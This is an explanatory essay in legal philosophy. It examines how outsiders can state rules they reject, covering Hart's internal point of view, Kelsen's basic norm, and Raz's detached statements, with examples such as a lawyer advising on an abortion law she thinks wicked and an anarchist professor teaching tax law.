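# Hart's Internal Point of View and Raz's Detached Statements: Speaking Within Rules and Values One Does Not Accept

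## What it means to use a community's rules and concepts without accepting them

People often state correctly what a set of rules requires of others while rejecting the rules themselves. Mullins (2017), in *Detachment and Deontic Language in Law*, describes a lawyer who thinks laws against abortion are wicked but tells a client "you have an obligation not to provide an abortion". Her advice may be correct, and the client can rely on it, but nobody who knows her views would think she had changed them. An atheist who teaches the history of canon law talks in much the same way, as does a grown child who has left the family's religion but still knows which foods not to serve when the parents visit. In this report, such a speaker is called an outsider, meaning a person or system that uses a community's rules or concepts without accepting them.

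Philosophers of law ask how anyone can describe the law in the language of duty without approving of it. In ethics, philosophers ask a related question about whether someone who rejects a community's values can properly understand its words for virtues and vices.

### Statements, endorsement and concepts

A normative statement says what someone ought to do, must do, may do or has a right to do. In *Law as the Union of Primary and Secondary Rules*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law* (1961), Hart gives the examples "You ought to take your hat off" and "It is wrong to say 'you was'". Each applies a standard that already exists. Carpentier points out in *Legal Statements* (2023) that applying a standard differs from making one, even when the words are the same. For example, a British statute provides that a contract must expressly identify, by name, class or description, any third party who is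 to have the right to enforce it. That sentence creates a requirement when it appears in the statute, but a textbook author can use the same sentence to tell students about the requirement, and can do so sincerely even while thinking the requirement silly.

Some philosophers, including Mullins, reserve "normative" for whatever gives a person a real reason to act. Mullins calls everything else a rule. McBride (2017), in *Detached Statements*, prefers a wider sense, in which a statement is normative if it sets up a notion of correctness according to some body of rules. The wider sense is better for thinking about outsiders, because the narrow one would settle by definition, without any argument, that a lawyer's advice about a worthless law is not normative.

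To endorse a rule is to hold that it is a proper guide to conduct, so that the people it covers ought to follow it. A driver who keeps to the speed limit because it saves lives, and thinks other drivers should too, endorses the limit. A driver who slows down only for cameras obeys the limit without endorsing it. Acceptance is looser. It is a standing disposition to treat a rule as a standard for oneself and others, for whatever reason. Mullins treats endorsement and acceptance as a single attitude, called commitment, and declines to analyse it further because a proper account might need a developed theory of everyday psychology. That is reasonable in an essay about language, but it leaves out a point on which Hart and Raz disagreed. Hart thought a judge could accept the law out of mere tradition, while Raz took sincere commitment to be moral.

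A thick concept both describes and evaluates. Calling an act "selfish", an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Ethical Concepts*, judges it bad in some respect and also implies that the agent put herself ahead of others to some significant degree. *Thick Ethical Concepts* contrasts such concepts with thin ones like "good", "bad" and "ought", which evaluate with little or no description. "Cruel", "courageous" and "chaste" are thick. The British philosopher Bernard Williams introduced the label in 1985 and described thick concepts as guiding action while being guided by the world. Whether an act is cruel depends on what happened, and its being cruel often gives someone a reason not to do it. Many people think that certain thick concepts embody values they should reject, which makes them outsiders to those concepts. An atheist may feel this way about "blasphemous",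 and plenty of believers feel this way about "lewd".

To grasp a concept is to be able to apply it to new cases as its competent users would. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Concepts* illustrates this test with an outsider who does not share the sexual morality behind the word "chaste" and has to work out what else it would apply to. Suppose she has memorised a list of acts that her neighbours call chaste. If she cannot tell whether the word applies to an act missing from the list, she has not grasped the concept. Philosophers have long disputed whether she could grasp it without some sympathy for her neighbours' values.

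Philosophers of law disagree about what it takes to have the concept of law. In its discussion of conceptual analysis, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nature of Law* (2001) describes one view, on which a person has the concept if they know the rules for using the word "law". But experienced judges, who surely know how to use the word, still argue about what makes something law in their own system, and it is hard to believe that they are merely talking past one another. On a richer view, having the concept also requires a wide range of beliefs and intuitions, tested against many imagined cases. If this view is right, an outsider can speak a community's language without error and still have much to learn about what its members mean.

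### Kelsen, Hart and Raz

Three legal philosophers supply most of the arguments about outsiders and law. Hans Kelsen (1881–1973), an Austrian jurist, held that neither force nor any other plain fact can explain legal obligation. In his view, anyone who interprets legal norms as binding must presuppose a "basic norm", roughly that the original constitution is to be obeyed, though presupposing it does not mean approving of it. H. L. A. Hart (1907–1992) replaced Kelsen's presupposition with a social practice. He held that law rests on officials who take what he called the internal point of view, using certain shared standards to guide and criticise conduct. Joseph Raz (1939–2022) asked how people outside that practice can still state the law in its own terms, and answered with a theory of detached statements. In *Joseph Raz*, a memoir for the British Academy, John Finnis ranks him as the outstanding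 investigator, for half a century, of how law's claims on conduct relate to those of morality. The praise carries some weight because Finnis is a leading natural lawyer and so belongs to the opposing camp.

All three were legal positivists, who hold that the existence and content of law depend on social facts and not on its merits. The nineteenth-century jurist John Austin gave the thesis its best-known wording: "The existence of law is one thing; its merit and demerit another." The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Positivism* gives the example that someone can know ancient Athenian law included the punishment of ostracism without knowing whether the punishment was justified.

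Natural lawyers hold that morality helps make law what it is. Their old slogan was that an unjust law is no law at all. Few defend it in that form today. The leading natural lawyers now argue mostly about whole legal systems, claiming for instance that a morally better system is better as a legal system. The American philosopher Ronald Dworkin opposed positivism on different grounds. He argued that the law consists of whatever follows from the best interpretation of a community's legal practice, meaning the one that both fits the practice and shows it in its most justifiable light.

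This dispute affects how an outsider can find out what the law requires. If the positivists are right that law is source-based, meaning that social facts such as enactments and rulings settle what it requires, a lawyer who despises a statute can learn its content by looking it up, much as a historian would. If Dworkin is right, she must work out what would best justify a practice that she may think has no justification. Positivism therefore makes it easy to see how outsiders know the law, but harder to see why anyone should describe a set of social facts with words like "duty" and "obligation". Raz called this the problem of the normativity of law. Mullins observes that many natural lawyers face it too, because they also allow that a particular rule can be legally valid without being a good one.

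### Four things an outsider might be able to do

Rejecting a rule leaves open how much one can do with it. At least four abilities are worth keeping apart:

1. Reporting what insiders believe: "Members of this church think that divorce is wrong."
2. Speaking in the insiders' own terms about what ought to be done: "You may not remarry."
3. Judging a new case as insiders would, when none of them has yet ruled on it.
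4. Acting on the rules, by following them or by applying them to other people.

A pollster can report what most church members think about divorce and still not know how to judge a couple's situation that the questionnaire left out. A clerk with a printed sheet can tell applicants what they must do, in the correct official vocabulary, and have the same trouble with a case the sheet doesn't cover. So someone who can report a community's views or speak in its terms can't necessarily judge new cases.

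Judgement is also easy to mistake for prediction. A gambler who has studied a cricket umpire for years may predict the umpire's decisions better than the players can, partly from knowing the umpire's habitual mistakes. A player who says "he was out" is applying the rule, and may be right when the umpire is wrong. An outsider whose verdicts match the insiders' has given good evidence of judgement, but the cases that best distinguish it from prediction are those where the insiders make mistakes they would correct on reflection.

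A person can act on a rule with any of the other abilities or with none. A tourist who takes off her shoes at a doorway because everyone else has done so acts on a rule she could not state. Mullins borrows a fuller case from the legal philosopher Eugenio Bulygin, in which a babysitter tells a child "you ought to go to bed now". The babysitter is describing an order the parents gave earlier and also getting the child to comply with it. The babysitter may think the bedtime absurdly early, but neither the words nor switching off the light would show it. The lawyer can speak and, if competent, judge, but her advice does not show whether she would obey the statute herself or drive a patient across the border.

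Endorsement is deliberately left off the list. For any outsider, we can ask which of the four items remain without it, and whether some remain only because the outsider temporarily takes on part of the insiders' outlook.

### The puzzle

Speaking has given philosophers the most trouble, because it raises a dilemma about the word "ought". Suppose first that "ought" expresses the speaker's endorsement. Swaminathan, in *Moore's Paradox and Normative Detachment*, explains why one might think so. The Cambridge philosopher G. E. Moore noticed that it is absurd to state a fact and then say that one does not believe it, as in "It is raining, but I do not believe that it is." Similarly, "You ought to keep your promise, but I am not in the least committed to your keeping it" leaves a listener wondering what the speaker meant. R. M. Hare, another British moral philosopher, made this a test, holding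 that an "ought" is not a moral "ought" if a speaker can use it without adhering to it. But if "ought" expresses endorsement, the lawyer who tells her client about the obligation and adds that the law is wicked is either insincere in the first statement or retracting it with the second. Yet the client will not be puzzled to hear her say both.

Suppose instead that the lawyer's words express no endorsement. Reading them as a report that legislators, courts and part of the public regard abortion as forbidden may make them true, but it leaves the client without an answer, because she asked what she herself was bound to do. A statement of what the law requires can also be true when the corresponding report of people's beliefs is false. If a town council passes a parking by-law that no driver has heard of, "You cannot park here" is true, though none of the drivers believes it. For a developed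 legal system, a report of what officials recognise as valid law comes much closer, since Hart himself made validity depend on criteria that officials accept. Even so, as Carpentier points out, this report still seems to describe a fact about officials, and it does not obviously describe a norm.

Carpentier, following Raz, says that how serious this is depends on what a norm is. If a norm is just a social practice, someone who fully describes the practice has also described the norm. But if a norm is a truth about what people ought to do, a speaker can't state it without saying what people ought to do, and so faces the charge of insincerity again.

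Several positivists, including Austin, treated legal statements as factual descriptions of one kind or another. Hart instead gave "obligation" separate meanings in law and in morals, so that a lawyer's use of the word carried no moral approval. Mullins objects that meanings would then multiply without limit, one for each body of rules, although people move between the oughts of law, games and manners all day without labelling them. Raz could not adopt Hart's solution because, though a positivist, he agreed with the natural lawyers that normative words mean the same in law as in morality. He therefore had to explain how a speaker can use these words with their full normative meaning without endorsing the rules. On more recent proposals, the speaker expresses acceptance of a practice or engages in a kind of pretence about what people should do. Swaminathan doubts that there is any such normative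 use to explain, and argues that Raz's own examples are not normative statements.

Others deny that anyone can describe rules neutrally. The Italian legal theorist Riccardo Guastini argues that apparently neutral statements of law are interpretations, and that interpretations always prescribe. Mullins reads Dworkin as committed to something similar. He replies that many linguists take the descriptive use of "ought" and "must" for granted outside the law, so anyone who denies it within the law should explain why law is an exception. The reply seems right for ordinary speech. A spectator who thinks the offside rule has ruined football can say that the referee had to disallow the goal without seeming to endorse the rule. But football is an easy case, because its rules make no demands on people who don't play. The lawyer's client never chose to be subject to the law, and when someone tells her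 that she has an obligation, it is natural to hear a claim about what she really ought to do.

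## The observer at the traffic lights: Hart's internal and external points of view

In *Law as the Union of Primary and Secondary Rules*, Hart illustrates the distinction between the internal and external points of view with an observer at a traffic light. The observer has watched the signal in a busy street for some time and will say only that when the light turns red, the traffic will probably stop. He treats the light as a natural sign, as people treat clouds as a sign of rain.

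### What the observer misses

Hart lets the observer record both that drivers regularly stop at red and that others react with hostility when someone doesn't, so he will know that a driver who goes through on red can expect horns and perhaps a fine. With that knowledge he could live in the town for years without getting into trouble. But Hart denies that the observer could describe the drivers' conduct in terms of rules, or of anything that depends on rules, such as obligation. The drivers treat the red light as a signal to stop, and so as a reason to stop. They also treat someone's driving through it as a reason to be angry, while the observer records their anger only as something that tends to follow.

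Suppose the light jams on red, and after five minutes drivers begin to edge across. The observer can revise his probabilities. The drivers have to ask whether crossing on a light that will never change breaks the rule or falls outside it. The observer cannot ask that question, and his figures would be the same whatever the answer.

Hart used the example against the predictive theory of obligation, on which "you have an obligation to do this" means roughly that you will suffer if you don't. Austin held a version of it, and later writers liked it because it seemed to explain obligation in plain scientific terms. Hart's simpler objection is that the theory makes a contradiction of remarks people ordinarily make and understand, such as that a man had a duty to report for military service even though he had bribed the police and ran no risk. His deeper objection is that breaking a rule justifies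 punishment as well as making it likely. In *The Foundations of a Legal System*, the next chapter of *The Concept of Law*, Hart says that when a judge declares a statute valid and sentences a thief under it, her statement is part of the reason for her decision, not a forecast of her own behaviour.

Threats explain obligation no better than predictions do. If a gunman orders someone to hand over his money, we might say afterwards that the victim was obliged to do so, but not that he had an obligation to. Whether someone was obliged to act depends mostly on what he believed and feared, but his obligations don't depend on that. A hardened swindler who disappears without paying the rent may feel no pressure at all, but he still has an obligation to pay it. The two are easy to confuse. Webber (2012), in *Some Internal Points of View and the Study of Law*, points out that the legal scholar James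 Allan does so when he explains the internal point of view by saying that people "feel obliged" to carry out the law's prescriptions.

### Rules and habits

Hart had prepared for this argument one chapter earlier, in *Sovereign and Subject*, with the story of a king named Rex. Austin had explained law by the people's habit of obeying a sovereign. Suppose the people have obeyed Rex for many years, then he dies and his son, Rex II, issues an order. Nobody has yet obeyed Rex II, so on Austin's theory his first order is not law, and everyone must wait to see whether a new habit forms. The habit of obeying Rex gives his son no right to legislate. Real monarchies usually avoid such gaps because people accept a rule about who succeeds.

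Hart therefore had to say what a rule has that a habit lacks. He compares a group that goes to the cinema on Saturday nights with a group whose men bare their heads on entering a church. In both groups most people behave alike most of the time, and an observer could chart either pattern. Hart finds three differences:

1. Nobody need criticise a person who stays at home on Saturday. A man who keeps his hat on in church has committed a fault in the group's eyes, and people will put pressure on him to take it off.
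2. The group treats the fact that he kept it on as a good reason for criticising him. Apart from a minority of hardened offenders, even the people who receive such criticism generally regard it as legitimate.
3. The cinema-goers need not know or care that other people go too. At least some of the churchgoers must look on baring the head as a standard for the whole group.

Hart calls this treatment of conduct as a common standard the internal aspect of rules, and says it requires a "critical reflective attitude". People show this attitude when they criticise others and themselves, demand that others conform, and admit that such demands are justified, usually in words like "ought", "must" and "wrong". Chess players, for instance, share a habit of moving the queen in the same way, but each also has views about how everyone should move it. They need not feel any inner compulsion to move it that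 way. Hart does not say how many people must take this attitude before a group has a rule, and he compares the question to asking how many hairs a man may have and still be bald.

Kaplan (2017), in *Attitude and the Normativity of Law*, isolates the attitude with an example about breakfast cereal. Most people eat cereal with milk, and most eat it with a spoon. Pouring orange juice over it is merely unusual, while scooping it up by hand is bad manners. An observer who only counted how often people did each thing might find the two regularities equally strong. Kaplan also explains that the attitude is "critical" because a person who accepts the spoon rule assesses particular breakfasts by it. She need not have assessed the rule itself.

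Hart reserved the word "obligation" for rules that people back with serious social pressure, typically because they think social life depends on them. He thought the word would mislead if applied to rules of etiquette or correct speech. So the man in church *ought* to take off his hat, while the driver at the red light has an *obligation* to stop.

Hart later narrowed the theory. Dworkin had pointed out that people who follow the same rule don't always do so because others follow it. Churchgoers may bare their heads partly because the others do, but someone who condemns murder would presumably condemn it whatever the neighbours thought. In the *Postscript* to the second edition of *The Concept of Law* (1994), Hart accepted the point and gave up the idea that his account explained morality. He kept it for conventional rules, where the group's general conformity is part of each member's reason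 for accepting the rule. He counted among these the rule of recognition, the standard by which officials identify the valid law of their system. An ordinary statute needs no practice of its own. Shapiro, in *What Is the Internal Point of View?* (2006), gives the example of jaywalking, which can be illegal where everyone does it, provided that officials accept the rule of recognition under which the ban is valid.

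### Four positions

Hart had two labels, internal and external, for more than two positions, and Shapiro sorts them out in a diagram. He first separates people who have to decide how to respond to a rule from people who study it. Those who have to decide may accept the rule or not. Those who study it may attend to what the rule means to its followers or leave that out. Applied to the traffic lights, the diagram comes out like this:

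| Position | Task | Point of view | What this person might say |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepting participant | Deciding what to do | Internal | "It's red, you have to stop." |
| Bad man | Deciding what to do | External | "There's a camera here, so I'd better stop." |
| Behaviourist observer | Describing | External | "When it's red, the traffic will probably stop." |
| Hermeneutic observer | Describing | External | "Drivers here treat a red light as a reason to stop." |

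The "bad man" in an 1897 essay by the American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes cares about the law only because of what may happen to him if he breaks it. The name is unfair to many people who share his attitude. In *Laws and Morals*, a later chapter of *The Concept of Law*, Hart says a legal system's rules may have to be forced on its "mere helpless victims" as well as on malefactors. A black South African who carried a pass under apartheid only to avoid arrest took the external point of view towards the pass laws, just as a burglar who looks out for cameras takes it towards the law of theft.

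The hermeneutic observer describes a rule as its followers see it, without accepting the rule. Hart wrote from this position, which Kramer, in *H. L. A. Hart*, calls the moderate external viewpoint. Hart told legal theorists to attend to the internal point of view, but he was not telling them to adopt it.

A related mistake, which Shapiro attributes to several distinguished commentators, is to read "internal" as "insider's". Hart complained that theories built around the bad man defined the internal point of view out of existence. But the bad man lives under the law, so a theory that describes the law as he sees it does describe an insider's view. Hart's complaint makes sense only if he meant one particular insider's view, that of the person who accepts the rules. Shapiro suggests "internalised" as a better synonym. Kaplan adds that geographical outsiders can take the internal point of view.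 A Dutch enthusiast for the Japanese tea ceremony who has never visited Japan, and who winces when a film gets a step wrong, is judging the actors by a standard she accepts.

### Acceptance without moral approval

Hart says in *Laws and Morals* that people may accept a legal system out of long-term self-interest, concern for others, an unreflecting inherited attitude, or a wish to do as others do. They may even search their consciences and conclude that they morally ought not to accept the system, yet continue to do so. Shapiro's example is a judge who applies the law to collect a pay cheque. On Shapiro's reading, a person accepts a rule by being committed to conforming to it, criticising people who break it, letting others criticise them unchallenged, and using evaluative words in such criticism.

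Dworkin, as Hart reports his view, argued that facts about what churchgoers do and think cannot by themselves give anyone a duty to take his hat off. On this view, a rule exists only if there is a "normative state of affairs", which Hart took to mean good moral grounds for doing what the rule requires. Hart replied that societies plainly have rules without such grounds, such as rules that bar people of a certain colour from parks and bathing beaches. He also rejected the weaker condition that people must *believe* there are good moral grounds, since some people who maintain such rules may do so out of deference to tradition while more or less seeing that the rules are wrong.

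The weaker condition still has defenders. Neil MacCormick, a Scottish legal philosopher and former student of Hart's, argued for it in 1978, and Richard Holton developed the argument in 1998. As Kaplan reconstructs it, they argue that accepting a rule involves believing there are reasons in favour of it, and that these reasons must be moral. Holton adds that an "unreflecting" attitude is hardly a reason anyone would offer for accepting the law, and concludes that Hart had confused the causes of acceptance with its justification.

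Kaplan thinks this mistranslates Hart. On Kaplan's reading, a person who accepts a rule treats it as a *source* of reasons and need not have any view about the reasons for having it. A churchgoer who is asked why a visitor should remove his hat may say "because that's what we do here" and have no idea why they do it. This reading fits what Hart wrote, and it removes the apparent contradiction, since an unreflecting person can use a rule to judge other people's conduct. It is less satisfying when the stakes are high. A judge who sends someone to prison because that is the rule, and who follows the rule for the salary, seems to owe the prisoner a better justification. Raz used the term "weak acceptance" for following a rule for one's own reasons without believing that its subjects ought to follow it, and he and Hart disagreed about whether such a judge could be sincere.

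Hart granted that talk of legal obligation often suggests approval. If someone says that you have a legal obligation and adds nothing else, *Laws and Morals* allows the presumption that the speaker sees no moral or other reason against fulfilling it. He explained that there is often little use in reminding people of a duty if you have conclusive reasons to urge against performing it. The presumption lapses when the lawyer who despises the abortion statute tells her client what it requires, because the client needs to know this whether or not anyone thinks the statute should be obeyed.

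### Internal and external statements

Hart paired each point of view with a kind of statement. His example of an internal statement, in *The Foundations of a Legal System*, begins "It is the law that …". Someone who says this applies the rule of recognition without mentioning it, as a cricketer who calls "Out" applies the rules of cricket without describing them. An external statement reports that other people accept a rule: "In England they recognise as law whatever the Queen in Parliament enacts."

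Hart illustrates the difference between internal and external statements with a by-law of the Oxfordshire County Council. The by-law is valid because the council made it under powers that a ministerial order conferred. The order is valid because a statute empowered the minister to make it, and the statute is valid because the Queen in Parliament enacted it. These are internal statements of law. After that, there are no further questions of validity to ask. One can still say that English courts use enactment by the Queen in Parliament as their final test, which is an external statement of fact, or that it is an excellent test, which is a statement of value.

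Philosophers have long disagreed about what internal statements mean. Many readers now take Hart to have been an expressivist about them, largely because of Toh's argument in *Hart's Expressivism and His Benthamite Project* (2005). Jotwell, an online journal that reviews legal scholarship, calls this the prevailing reading. Expressivists about morality hold that "Keeping one's promises is good" expresses the speaker's attitude rather than attributing a property to promise-keeping. On the corresponding view of law, "This statute is valid" expresses the speaker's acceptance of the rule of recognition rather than stating a fact.

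Shapiro reads Hart in much the same way. On his reading, a person who says that the law bans vehicles from the park expresses acceptance of the rule of recognition and also expresses, without stating it, the judgement that the ban passes that rule's tests. External statements, by contrast, state facts. "They have a rule here about hats in church" is true if the people there behave and think in certain ways. Hart therefore treats claims that a rule of recognition exists as true or false, but claims that particular laws are valid as neither.

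The reading gives Hart a good answer to the Scandinavian realists, a group of legal philosophers who were influential when he wrote. They thought that calling a rule valid ascribed a mysterious property to it, and some of them proposed to replace such talk with predictions about courts. Hart thought this replacement was a mistake, but he also wanted to avoid mysterious properties. If "valid" expresses an attitude, there is no need to find such a property. Finlay and Plunkett (2018), who defend a theory close to Toh's, say the approach is "tailor-made" for explaining the practical uses of legal statements. It explains, for example, why calling a rule valid normally goes with being ready to follow it.

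Hart's text is less decisive than this suggests. He writes that we can "simply say" that a valid rule is one that satisfies all the criteria of the rule of recognition, and that this is incorrect only in so far as it might hide the internal character of the statement. He seems to think that validity has an ordinary factual meaning, and to be adding a warning about how people use the word. Expressivism also has trouble with sentences in which nobody asserts that a rule is valid. "If the by-law is valid, the tenant owes nothing" seems to use "valid" in its normal sense, yet the speaker may have no opinion about the by-law. This is the Frege–Geach problem, which expressivists about ethics have worked on for decades.

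Shapiro points to a weaker position, that legal statements characteristically express acceptance but their meaning does not consist in expressing it. A judge who says that failing to pay tax is an offence seems to be condemning it, and any sensible theory of law must allow for that. The weaker position suits outsiders better because it lets the lawyer who thinks the statute wicked call it valid while making clear that she does not accept it. If acceptance were part of what "valid" means, she could again be accused of insincerity.

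### Understanding a rule and willing it

MacCormick thought that the internal point of view had a cognitive element and a volitional one. The cognitive element is understanding conduct in light of the standard people are using. The volitional element is wanting the standard kept, for reasons that seem good to oneself. The hermeneutic observer has the first element but not the second. Carpentier notes that MacCormick called statements made from this position hermeneutical. MacCormick also held that the observer's understanding depends on other people's commitment, because if nobody cared whether drivers stopped at red lights, there would be no standard to understand.

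Understanding a rule and accepting it vary independently, which Hart's labels tend to obscure. A tax evader may understand the tax code far better than the honest people who support it. Many conscientious drivers want everyone to obey the traffic laws but could not say what a flashing amber light requires. So we cannot infer how well someone understands a rule from the fact that they take the external point of view. The observer at the traffic lights and the bad man both take it, but the bad man may know exactly what the rule is.

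The British philosopher Peter Winch had already argued in *The Idea of a Social Science* (1958) that understanding people means grasping the standards they use, drawing on Wittgenstein's remarks about following a rule. *Peter Winch and H.L.A. Hart* (2007) traces the beginnings of Hart's internal point of view to that book, but finds that Winch wanted to explain what participants are doing, while Hart wanted to explain how the law enables judges and law-abiding citizens to work out what they *ought* to do. At the traffic lights, a follower of Winch would ask what makes a row of stationary cars an instance of obeying a signal. Hart's question is closer to that of a driver who sees the light change and asks what she ought to do.

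### Must a theorist take part?

Dworkin objected to Hart's method. As Hart understood the criticism, any adequate theory has to account for the law as participants see it, and nobody can do that as an external observer. According to Kramer, Dworkin held that a theorist must instead write as a committed participant and try to show the practice in its most appealing light.

Hart died in 1992, leaving an unfinished reply to Dworkin. *The Debate That Never Was* (Stavropoulos, 2017) recounts that an edited version came out as the *Postscript* in 1994. Dworkin presented a paper in response that September.

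Hart's main reply to the objection is that describing an attitude does not require sharing it. "Description may still be description, even when what is described is an evaluation," he wrote. A theorist has to understand what it is to accept a rule, and in that limited sense must be able to put himself in an insider's place, but he can do this without accepting the rule himself. Even if accepting the law always involved believing that it is morally justified, the theorist could record that too.

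By then Dworkin had conceded that there was room for other kinds of legal theory, but warned that questions about the sense of legal propositions pervade the issues Hart had discussed. Hart took this to imply that even a descriptive theorist would have to interpret such propositions in the way that best justified the law. He saw no reason to agree, because even if judges everywhere settled questions of meaning by asking what would best justify their law, the theorist could report that they did so.

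Kramer supports Hart's approach for its scope. Hart wanted a theory that applied to every clear case of a legal system, including those whose officials pursue wicked or selfish aims. Dworkin's method, which requires theorists to present each practice at its most appealing, is poorly suited to explaining what a decent regime and a malevolent one have in common. Kramer also notes that opponents of positivism need not adopt Dworkin's method. Finnis, for example, thinks legal theory should concentrate on officials with morally good aims, but he still describes those officials from outside.

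Hart seems right that an outsider can describe what insiders accept, as anthropologists do. His reply is weaker for cases that insiders have not settled. He concedes in the *Postscript* that judges may agree that a moral test is part of their law but disagree about what it requires. An observer can record both the agreement and the disagreement. But to say which judge is right, the observer would have to argue about the test as the judges do. Hart's reply does not address whether this means joining the practice or only thinking for a while as its members do.

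### What the two-way division leaves out

Even people who accept the law can view it in different ways that all count as "internal". Webber asks whether legislators, judges and police officers share one internal point of view, and whether the law gives officials the same reasons for action that it gives everyone else. A legislator may see a speed limit as something to improve, while a police officer on patrol has to take it as it stands.

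The more serious gap concerns people who do not accept the law at all. Hart's category for what they say is the external statement, which reports what others accept or predicts what others will do. Yet one of his own examples does not fit this category. He says in *The Foundations of a Legal System* that a good way to teach Roman law is to speak as if the system were still in force and solve problems in its terms. He mentions this to show that people can sensibly discuss the validity of rules in a system that ended long ago. But a teacher who tells a class that a certain slave could not own property is not reporting what Romans accepted, or at least is not using those words to do so. She also does not accept the rule, and may find it abhorrent.

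The lawyer with the abortion client is in the same position with a living system. She may be an excellent hermeneutic observer, able to explain how judges and prosecutors see the statute. But when she advises her client, she uses exactly the same words as a supporter of the statute would. *Peter Winch and H.L.A. Hart* suggests that legal philosophers have paid too much attention to the contrast between internal and external viewpoints, and too little to the contrast between engaged and detached viewpoints among people reasoning about what to do. Raz had already proposed that statements like the lawyer's are detached, and Hart later accepted the idea, somewhat reluctantly according to Carpentier. In *Raz on Detachment, Acceptance and Describability*, Toh has since defended Hart's original analysis against the charge that it cannot account for detached statements.

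## The anarchist professor and the Catholic adviser: Raz's detached statements

Raz came to the idea of a detached statement partly through Kelsen, about whom he published an essay in 1974. Kelsen held two views that are hard to combine. He thought that to call a law valid is to say that people ought to do what it prescribes. Carpentier explains that, for Kelsen, norms exist by being valid, so anyone who says that there is a valid tax law has already said that people ought to pay the tax. But Kelsen also thought that legal scholars should describe the law without judging it morally, and a scholar who writes that people ought to pay seems to be making a moral judgement.

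### Kelsen's basic norm

Kelsen called his theory "pure". He complained that legal philosophers either mixed law up with morality and politics or reduced it to a branch of natural or social science, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Pure Theory of Law* describes his project as an attempt to avoid both. In *General Theory of Law and State* (1945), Kelsen uses murder to separate law from morality. Morality simply requires people not to kill, while the law provides that if someone does kill, another person designated by the legal order shall apply a certain measure of coercion to the killer. *Purity and Constraints in Legal Theory* gives an example that separates law from fact as well. The President of Argentina may have a legal obligation to live in Buenos Aires even after moving to the coast, and even if no moral reason bears on where presidents live.

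If legal obligation is neither a fact nor a moral truth, it is hard to see where it comes from. To answer this, Kelsen compared a tax official with a gangster. Both demand money and can back the demand with force, but we say that only the official's demand creates an obligation. Kelsen's explanation was that a further norm authorises the official. The official acts under a regulation, which a minister made under a statute, which a legislature passed under the constitution. That constitution may have replaced an older one under the older one's amendment rules, but eventually we reach a first constitution, made by a revolutionary assembly or a conqueror whom no earlier law authorised. We can report that the assembly met and voted, but Kelsen held that no "ought" follows from facts alone. Anyone who treats the tax demand as valid must therefore presuppose that people ought to behave as the first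 constitution prescribes. Kelsen called this presupposition the basic norm.

Hart's chain of authority, which ran from an Oxfordshire by-law up to the Queen in Parliament, ended in something that officials do. Kelsen's chain could not end there, because what officials do is a fact, and he held that a norm can be derived only from another norm. He thought that religious obligation had the same structure. If a child asks why he should obey his father, a believer may answer that God commands children to obey their parents. If the child then asks why he should obey God, the believer has no further norm to offer. Scholars can presuppose the basic norm for any coercive order that is by and large effective, however wicked.

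Raz saw two functions in Kelsen's basic norm, according to *Joseph Raz on Kelsen's Basic Norm* (1982). It explains why separate laws form one legal system, since they all derive their authority from the same presupposition. It is also meant to explain why those laws are binding, but Raz thought this part of Kelsen's account was incomplete.

### The anarchist who became a professor

Raz began by distinguishing two ideas of what makes a standard a norm, which he called social normativity and justified normativity. On the first, a standard is a norm if a society in fact upholds it as binding. On the second, it is a norm only if people really ought to follow it. A village rule that keeps women off the council has social normativity if the villagers treat it as binding, which a visitor could establish by watching and asking. It has justified normativity only if women ought to stay off the council.

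Hart explained law in terms of social normativity. Raz argued that Kelsen used only justified normativity. If Raz is right, Kelsen agreed with the natural lawyers about what a norm is but, unlike them, held that a scholar can describe a norm without judging its merits.

Kelsen's remarks about anarchists show how uncomfortable this position was. In his earlier work, he used the anarchist as an example of someone who refuses to presuppose the basic norm and sees only coercion where other people see rights and duties. He withdrew the example as misleading in the second edition of *Pure Theory of Law*, which appeared in English in 1967. He now said that anarchism is a political attitude, and that even an anarchist could, as a professor of law, describe the law as a system of valid norms without approving of it. He added that jurists who disapproved of capitalist law had written many of the textbooks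 on its rights and duties.

The correction is sensible. An anarchist who teaches tax law has to be able to tell her students that landlords owe tax on their rents, and the students won't infer that she approves of the tax. But the correction doesn't explain what she does when she presupposes the basic norm. If she accepts that people ought to obey the constitution, she is no longer an anarchist. If she merely notes that other people accept this, she is making a claim about those people, which is the sociology Kelsen wanted to avoid.

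### Hart's suggestions to Kelsen

Hart, who debated Kelsen at Berkeley in 1961, offered him two ways of understanding what the professor is doing. One was that she mentions normative words without using them. "Paris is crowded" uses the word "Paris", while "'Paris' has five letters" mentions it. Martin Golding had proposed reading Kelsen this way, so that "Under this statute, one ought to pay" would mean that the statute has the same meaning as the words "one ought to pay". A professor who only explains what a text means has not endorsed it.

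Kelsen rejected the suggestion, insisting, by Carpentier's account, that legal scholars express what the words mean rather than mention them. Another reason to side with him is that a repealed statute means exactly what it meant before its repeal, and a statute in a novel may mean the same as a real one. So a student who learns only that a text means "one ought to pay" has not learned whether anyone owes anything.

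Hart's other suggestion was that the professor resembles an interpreter. A German officer in a prisoner-of-war camp shouts "Stehen Sie auf!" at English-speaking prisoners, and an interpreter calls out "Stand up!" The interpreter uses the words "stand up" and does not merely mention them, but the order remains the officer's. The interpreter thus speaks normative language without being the source of its authority, and may not want the prisoners to obey.

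But the Argentine legal philosopher Eugenio Bulygin objected that an interpreter's job is not to describe. The professor's statement can be true or false, while "Stand up!" is neither, though it may be a good or bad translation. We could take the interpreter to mean "The officer said 'stand up'", which is a description, but then the interpreter is mentioning words again, an account Kelsen had already rejected. The comparison is also weak because a detached statement may have no original to translate. An accountant who tells a widow that she owes £412 has combined several statutes, a court ruling and the widow's bank statements, and no official has yet said that she owes that amount.

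### The legal man

Raz's solution was to distinguish two ways of presupposing the basic norm. A loyal citizen may presuppose it as part of her own outlook, believing that people ought to obey the constitution. A scholar presupposes it only for professional purposes, without committing herself to it.

To explain what the scholar does, Raz imagined a "legal man" who accepts all the law of his country as binding and has no other values. The second condition matters because ordinary supporters of the law have other commitments. A judge who respects the law may also think that landlords ought to forgive the debts of the poor, and if we asked her what a tenant ought to do, she might draw on both, whereas the legal man would draw only on the law. When the anarchist professor says that landlords ought to pay tax on their rents, she is stating what ought to be done from the legal man's point of view.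 She adopts that point of view for the lecture and need not agree with it.

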